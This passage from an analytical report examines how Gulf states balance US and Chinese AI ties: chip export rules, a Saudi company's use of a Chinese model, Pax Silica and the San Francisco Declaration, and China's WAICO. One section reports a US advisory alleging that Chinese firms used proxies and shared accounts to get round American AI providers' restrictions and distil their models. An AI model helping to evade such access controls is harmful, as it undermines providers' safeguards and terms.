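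US export rules don't clearly forbid the arrangement either. In May 2025 BIS warned of "potential consequences" if American chips were used for the "training and inference of Chinese AI models". Inference means running a model to answer questions, so that phrase could describe humain-m3 on any American chip. The policy itself is narrower. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), it concerns training models for companies based in China, which may require a licence if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A Saudi company running a downloaded model for Saudi users is very different from that case.

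### American pressure over Chinese models

Washington has since turned more attention to the models themselves. In September 2026, days after Humain unveiled humain-m3, three US security agencies accused MiniMax and five other Chinese companies of copying American AI on an industrial scale. The others are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI.

The accusation concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. But they say the six companies used proxies and shared accounts to get around American companies' restrictions, and extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude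 and GPT. The agencies believe the Chinese government likely knew. China has dismissed the claims, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

The advisory's summary accuses DeepSeek of using distillation to train its R1 and V3 models, and Alibaba of using it to improve Qwen. It says only that MiniMax "also engaged" in the practice, without naming a MiniMax model. So the summary gives no direct evidence that humain-m3 contains anything taken from an American competitor, though it gives American officials a reason to ask whether the model does.

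Three of the six (DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax) developed models that Gulf organisations already use or build on. If Washington treated these models as it treats Huawei equipment, the Gulf would face serious consequences.

So far, Washington is not known to have demanded that Humain drop MiniMax. The advisory warns organisations about distillation and recommends defences, but it does not ban the use of the six companies' models. The US government also has less direct control over models than over chips, because a Saudi company can download a Chinese model without any American exporter needing a licence. It can, however, attach conditions to the chips that run the model. American pressure now covers models as well as chips, but Washington still relies on its control of chips to enforce its wishes.

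### Diversion, and the argument that refusal helps Huawei

The original worry about Gulf chip sales is that buyers could divert the chips by reselling them or giving others remote access. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, of passing some of them on.

In mid-November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, suppliers now need a licence for any data centre in the world that serves companies based in China, above a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which is small compared with the Abu Dhabi campus. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as covering data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, but BIS refers to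 data centres in third countries, which supports Stan's broader reading.

On that reading, the rule applies to G42 and Humain if they rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. It also requires data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership, so the Gulf companies must now do part of the checking.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. No Gulf state is on that list, but this is weak evidence of trust because five of the six already needed licences and the UAE has its own system. Congress may add further controls. Hancock reports that Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive, which lasted less than two weeks, gave lawmakers a new argument for chip-control bills. Gulf governments feared slower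 approvals as a result.

Opponents of tight limits reply that a country refused American chips will buy Chinese ones. Nvidia, AMD and many of the countries concerned made this case against the diffusion rule, according to PBS's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The chipmakers had sales to protect, and the evidence from 2025 does little to support their argument. Huawei had so few chips to export that a Gulf government without access to Nvidia could not have filled its data centres with them.

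The argument is stronger over a longer period. If Huawei learns to make good AI chips in large numbers, an American refusal to sell could give it a foothold as lasting as its 5G networks. Selling chips under strict conditions is a reasonable way to guard against that while limiting diversion. But it does not secure the rest of the system. Humain had already won approval for its American chips when it went to Shanghai for a model.

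## How do Gulf governments describe their position, and what have they signed?

Gulf governments have signed texts on AI with both the United States and China, but the American ones go further. The UAE and Qatar have joined Pax Silica and committed to help protect sensitive technology. With China, the six Gulf states have agreed as a group only to explore cooperation on AI, and none appears to have joined the AI organisation that Beijing launched in July 2026. Officials tend to praise whichever power they are addressing, and the label "non-aligned" comes from analysts.

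### The summit with ASEAN and China

On 27 May 2025 the GCC states met China and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, in Kuala Lumpur. On AI, ASEAN's *Joint Statement* (2025) gives little support to the idea that the summit was a counterweight to President Trump's Gulf tour two weeks earlier, when he announced large chip deals.

AI comes up twice in nine pages, both times in paragraph 5. The first mention is in an item on "exploring" a framework for the digital economy, which lists AI between financial technology and start-ups. The second is in an item on "exploring" partnerships in areas such as AI, blockchain, quantum computing and smart cities. The leaders used firmer language on other subjects. They promised to promote cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's infrastructure programme, and looked forward to an early conclusion of the China–GCC free trade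 talks.

Paragraph 8 leaves the work to "mutually agreed activities", including through existing channels such as the China–GCC one. The statement sets no budget or deadline and creates no AI body, so a Gulf government could honour it without doing anything about AI with China.

The vague wording probably wasn't a concession to Washington, because the GCC and ASEAN also agreed only to "explore" cooperation on AI, 5G networks and data flows in a declaration they issued the same day without China. They were slightly more definite about transport, where they planned to exchange experience in using AI.

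The three parties do not appear to have started a joint AI project since. China has mostly conducted its AI diplomacy in the Gulf with individual governments. In February 2026, for example, a subcommittee of the main China–Saudi joint committee met by video and agreed to develop cooperation on AI and the digital economy, according to Xinhua.

### Pax Silica

The UAE attended the first Pax Silica meeting in Washington in December 2025. Qatar signed the founding declaration on 12 January 2026, and the UAE signed two days later, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). By the summer the group had 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

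Its texts use soft language too. In the founding declaration, which the Lithuanian government has published, the members "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology and "understand the importance of" cooperating to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". In June 2026 the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's foreign ministry has published. Its signatories "explore" exporting AI technology together, the same verb used in Kuala Lumpur.

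That statement also supports "trusted" AI models, both open and closed, but does not define "trusted". The UAE can therefore sign it while a university in Abu Dhabi builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

Pax Silica differs from Kuala Lumpur mainly in what members hope to get. Saeed Al Hajeri, the Emirati minister of state who signed for the UAE, said membership would help Emirati investments move faster through the US committee that screens foreign purchases for security risks. Six months later the UAE also received its exemption from chip licences. Qatar had joined too but received no exemption, so membership alone evidently isn't enough to get one.

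The UAE has offered closer monitoring of American chips in return. In February 2026 G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where the chips are in its data centres, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) describes the system as relying on cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits. If it works, G42 would find it much harder to rent the chips secretly to a Chinese customer. That is a bigger concession than anything in the declaration, but it is only a proposal so far, and G42 wants its exemption renewed.

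Pax Silica had produced few tangible results by the summer of 2026. Bean supports the initiative but acknowledges complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala is a proposed investor in a Pax Silica fund, along with SoftBank of Japan and Temasek of Singapore.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the UAE and Qatar signed a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration, with eight other Pax Silica members: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. One of its aims is to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). This aim overlaps heavily with the American worry about diversion.

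The signatories agreed to protect two kinds of assets, which Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) sets out:

- **Sensitive technologies** include goods, software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage.
- **Critical infrastructure** includes ports, energy networks, communications systems and the digital platforms that manage them.

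They also committed to reducing "excessive dependencies" by using diverse, trusted suppliers, and called for stronger enforcement of national rules against undue access or control.

The commitment on infrastructure covers telecom networks, which is awkward for the UAE and Qatar because Huawei supplies operators in both countries. The signatories warn of hostile control over these networks and unauthorised exposure of the data they carry, and American officials have made much the same complaint about Huawei for years. But nobody has reported a commitment to remove existing equipment, and the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The UAE and Qatar can therefore sign it and keep their current networks, at least until they are asked to apply the commitment.

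The declaration proposes five working groups. They would deal with:

- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI across the economy
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

In January 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, promised working groups in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. Ten months later the groups were still only a proposal, though the Kuala Lumpur statement did not propose any AI group.

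Trump was also due to meet Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin four days after the signing, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds chip race* (2026).

### Where the other four Gulf states stand

Only two of the six Gulf states are known to have joined Pax Silica:

| State | Pax Silica | June 2026 AI statement | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
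| Qatar | Joined 12 January 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| UAE | Joined 14 January 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Bahrain | Not a member as of June 2026 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Saudi Arabia | First talks in January 2026, no sign of joining | No sign of signing | Did not sign |
| Kuwait | No sign of joining | No sign of signing | Did not sign |
| Oman | No sign of joining | No sign of signing | Did not sign |

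Saudi Arabia's absence from Pax Silica stands out because of the size of its AI plans. Helberg held a first round of talks in Riyadh in January 2026 and described them as in the "early stages", according to Gulf News' *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains*.

Saudi Arabia has stayed out of Pax Silica but has its own AI agreement with Washington. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman and Trump signed a memorandum of understanding at the White House in November 2025. It gave the kingdom access to advanced American AI systems, subject to safeguards, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

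Saudi Arabia's absence may have more to do with Israel than with China. Israel is a member, and Helberg said that bringing it together with Qatar "effectively fast-tracks diplomatic normalisation". Saudi Arabia has no diplomatic relations with Israel. According to Chatham House's *Saudi Arabia still views the US as its main strategic partner* (2026), it argues that close ties with Washington should not depend on joining the Abraham Accords, the agreements under which the UAE and Bahrain recognised Israel in 2020. Riyadh could be uncomfortable joining a group that Washington presents as a path to normalisation, even if it had no objection to the technology rules. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to treat the Saudi absence as a gesture towards Beijing.

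### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China now has its own AI group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the group's purpose is to promote international cooperation on AI and its governance.

No Gulf state appears to have joined the World AI Cooperation Organization. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders. Developing Telecoms observes that no major country aligned with the United States was a founder. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica,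 Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Iran had attacked Gulf states a few months earlier, so its membership is unlikely to have made the organisation more attractive to them.

WAICO sets no conditions on members' values or system of government, so the Gulf monarchies would have no trouble qualifying. Fear of annoying Washington is an obvious explanation for their absence. They may also be waiting for WAICO to settle its leadership and governance, which it was still doing after the signing, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

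The Gulf states don't need to join to benefit from Chinese programmes. Xinhua reports that China plans to build AI cooperation centres with the Arab League, to which all six Gulf states belong. It also plans to offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years.

### What officials say

Emirati officials describe the relationship with Washington in terms of trust and access. On the day the UAE joined Pax Silica, Al Hajeri told The National that membership meant "having access to technology that a lot of countries do not have". He added that this access came "in a very structured way", a euphemism for American controls.

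The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, presented the same decision as a matter of principle, writing that the future of AI must rest on "trust and resilient global partnerships" (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*, 2026). In June, Al Hajeri promised an "unwavering commitment" to Pax Silica's success, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*.

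The UAE still sought good relations with China. Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, went to Beijing to meet Xi Jinping on 14 April 2026, three months after the UAE joined Pax Silica.

Saudi officials have been more openly enthusiastic about Chinese technology, at least to Chinese audiences. Warner reported that on 30 August 2026 a senior Saudi government official, answering a question from Chinese state media, praised a "great wave" of scientific innovation coming from China. Humain unveiled its Chinese-built model four days later. Praise was to be expected in that setting, and it didn't commit the kingdom to anything. But Humain's chief executive was speaking to an American outlet when he pledged to avoid Huawei, so Saudi remarks to either side warrant the same caution.

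In January 2026, SDAIA, the Saudi data and AI authority, called China an important partner in developing AI and computing because of China's advanced expertise, according to Xinhua. Saudi officials held their first talks with Helberg about Pax Silica the same month.

Qatar's clearest statement of its position is probably the San Francisco Declaration, in which Qatar, the UAE and the other signatories call themselves "aligned partners". The phrase is about protecting technology and infrastructure and doesn't rule out trade with China, but it is an odd thing for a government to sign if it wants to be seen as neutral.

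None of these officials calls their country "non-aligned", and the word does not appear in the Kuala Lumpur statement either. Its absence is weak evidence of whether these governments are hedging. As Kuik pointed out, states that hedge almost never admit it, so a hedging government and one that had firmly chosen Washington would both probably avoid the term.

### Have the Gulf states already chosen?

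Some analysts think the Gulf states have already chosen between the United States and China. *From Crude to Compute* (2025), published by the Middle East Institute, an American think tank, compares an American "stack", or full set of AI layers, with a Chinese one and argues for a partnership between the United States and the GCC. Another article from the institute finds that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have shown "a clear preference for the U.S. stack", citing their work with American companies and their investment in American AI infrastructure.

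This is right for chips and the largest data centres, but less convincing for a whole stack, because Chinese suppliers remain important in phone networks and models.

The article also warns, as the chipmakers did, that China would gain if Washington turned these countries away. That weakens the claim that they have chosen a side, because it implies they could still turn to China.

Obaid AlZaabi, an Emirati political analyst, makes a stronger claim about the UAE alone. He argues that Washington demanded exclusivity in exchange for a place in the AI revolution. "So the UAE had to pick — and we picked the United States," he said in *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026), a report by the Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS. AlZaabi is not a government official, despite the "we". His account fits G42, whose chief executive said much the same in 2023. It doesn't fit the UAE as a whole,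 because Baidu's driverless taxis carry passengers in Dubai and Alibaba opened a second data centre there in October 2025.

In May 2025, just after Trump's tour, Tobias Feakin wrote in *Silicon Sandstorms*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, that many Gulf capitals still preferred "balancing, not choosing". He pointed to Huawei's cloud services and to Chinese smart city and surveillance projects, but cited no Gulf official. He also noted that China was offering open-weight models to countries that wanted a way around American restrictions. But Humain's American chips had already been approved when it turned to MiniMax, so it seems to have wanted the Chinese model to supplement American technology rather than replace it.

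ECFR argued in November 2025 that the Gulf states had "no intention of permanently cutting technological ties with China" and wanted to be a "neutral AI hub" where companies from rival powers could invest and train models without political friction. It cited Alibaba's Dubai data centre and memoranda of understanding that Saudi Arabia signed in September 2025 with three Chinese technology companies, BOE, Kyland and Tsinghua Unigroup. Such memoranda usually commit the parties to very little.

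The neutral hub has since become harder to build. Under the American remote-access rule of November 2026, a Gulf company can't freely rent its best chips to both sides. The UAE and Qatar also joined Pax Silica after ECFR and RUSI had published. The two think tanks' reading now fits Saudi Arabia better than the UAE.

ECFR adds that the Gulf has European options too, which the others mostly miss. France and the UAE agreed in May 2025 on a 1.4-gigawatt AI campus, and G42 is working with iGenius on a supercomputing centre in Italy. These projects use American chips, at least in the Italian case, so they offer little protection against a US export ban. They could still give Gulf investors a stake in AI systems that neither Washington nor Beijing governs.

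Not every purchase is necessarily a hedge. During the 2026 war, Saudi Arabia sought counter-drone systems from Ukraine because the United States was struggling to keep up with demand. CSIS's *How the Iran War Weighs on the U.S.-Saudi Partnership* argues that the kingdom was "not simply hedging" but meeting urgent needs. The same could be true of a Saudi company that buys a Chinese AI model because it is good at Arabic and reasonably priced.

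Chinese sources mostly avoid the question of whether Gulf states must choose between the United States and China. In July 2026 Xinhua described an emerging framework for AI cooperation with Saudi Arabia that fitted both China's five-year plan and the kingdom's development programme. Its examples included three agreements that the Saudi company NHC Innovation signed in June with Huawei, Lenovo and ByteDance. Another was a joint AI centre that the Chinese company SenseTime and King Saud University agreed to set up in November 2025, the month of the crown prince's White House visit. The article gives no contract values and doesn't mention the United States or its chip controls.

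Other Chinese accounts are more combative. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) contrasts two paths, an open one led by China through WAICO and an American one built on export controls. Xi made a similar contrast when he said AI governance should be a "symphony of global cooperation" and not one country's solo. Gulf governments have good reason to like the idea of cooperating with everyone, since it would let them keep buying from both sides. But so far they have not joined the countries that endorsed Xi's version by becoming members of WAICO.
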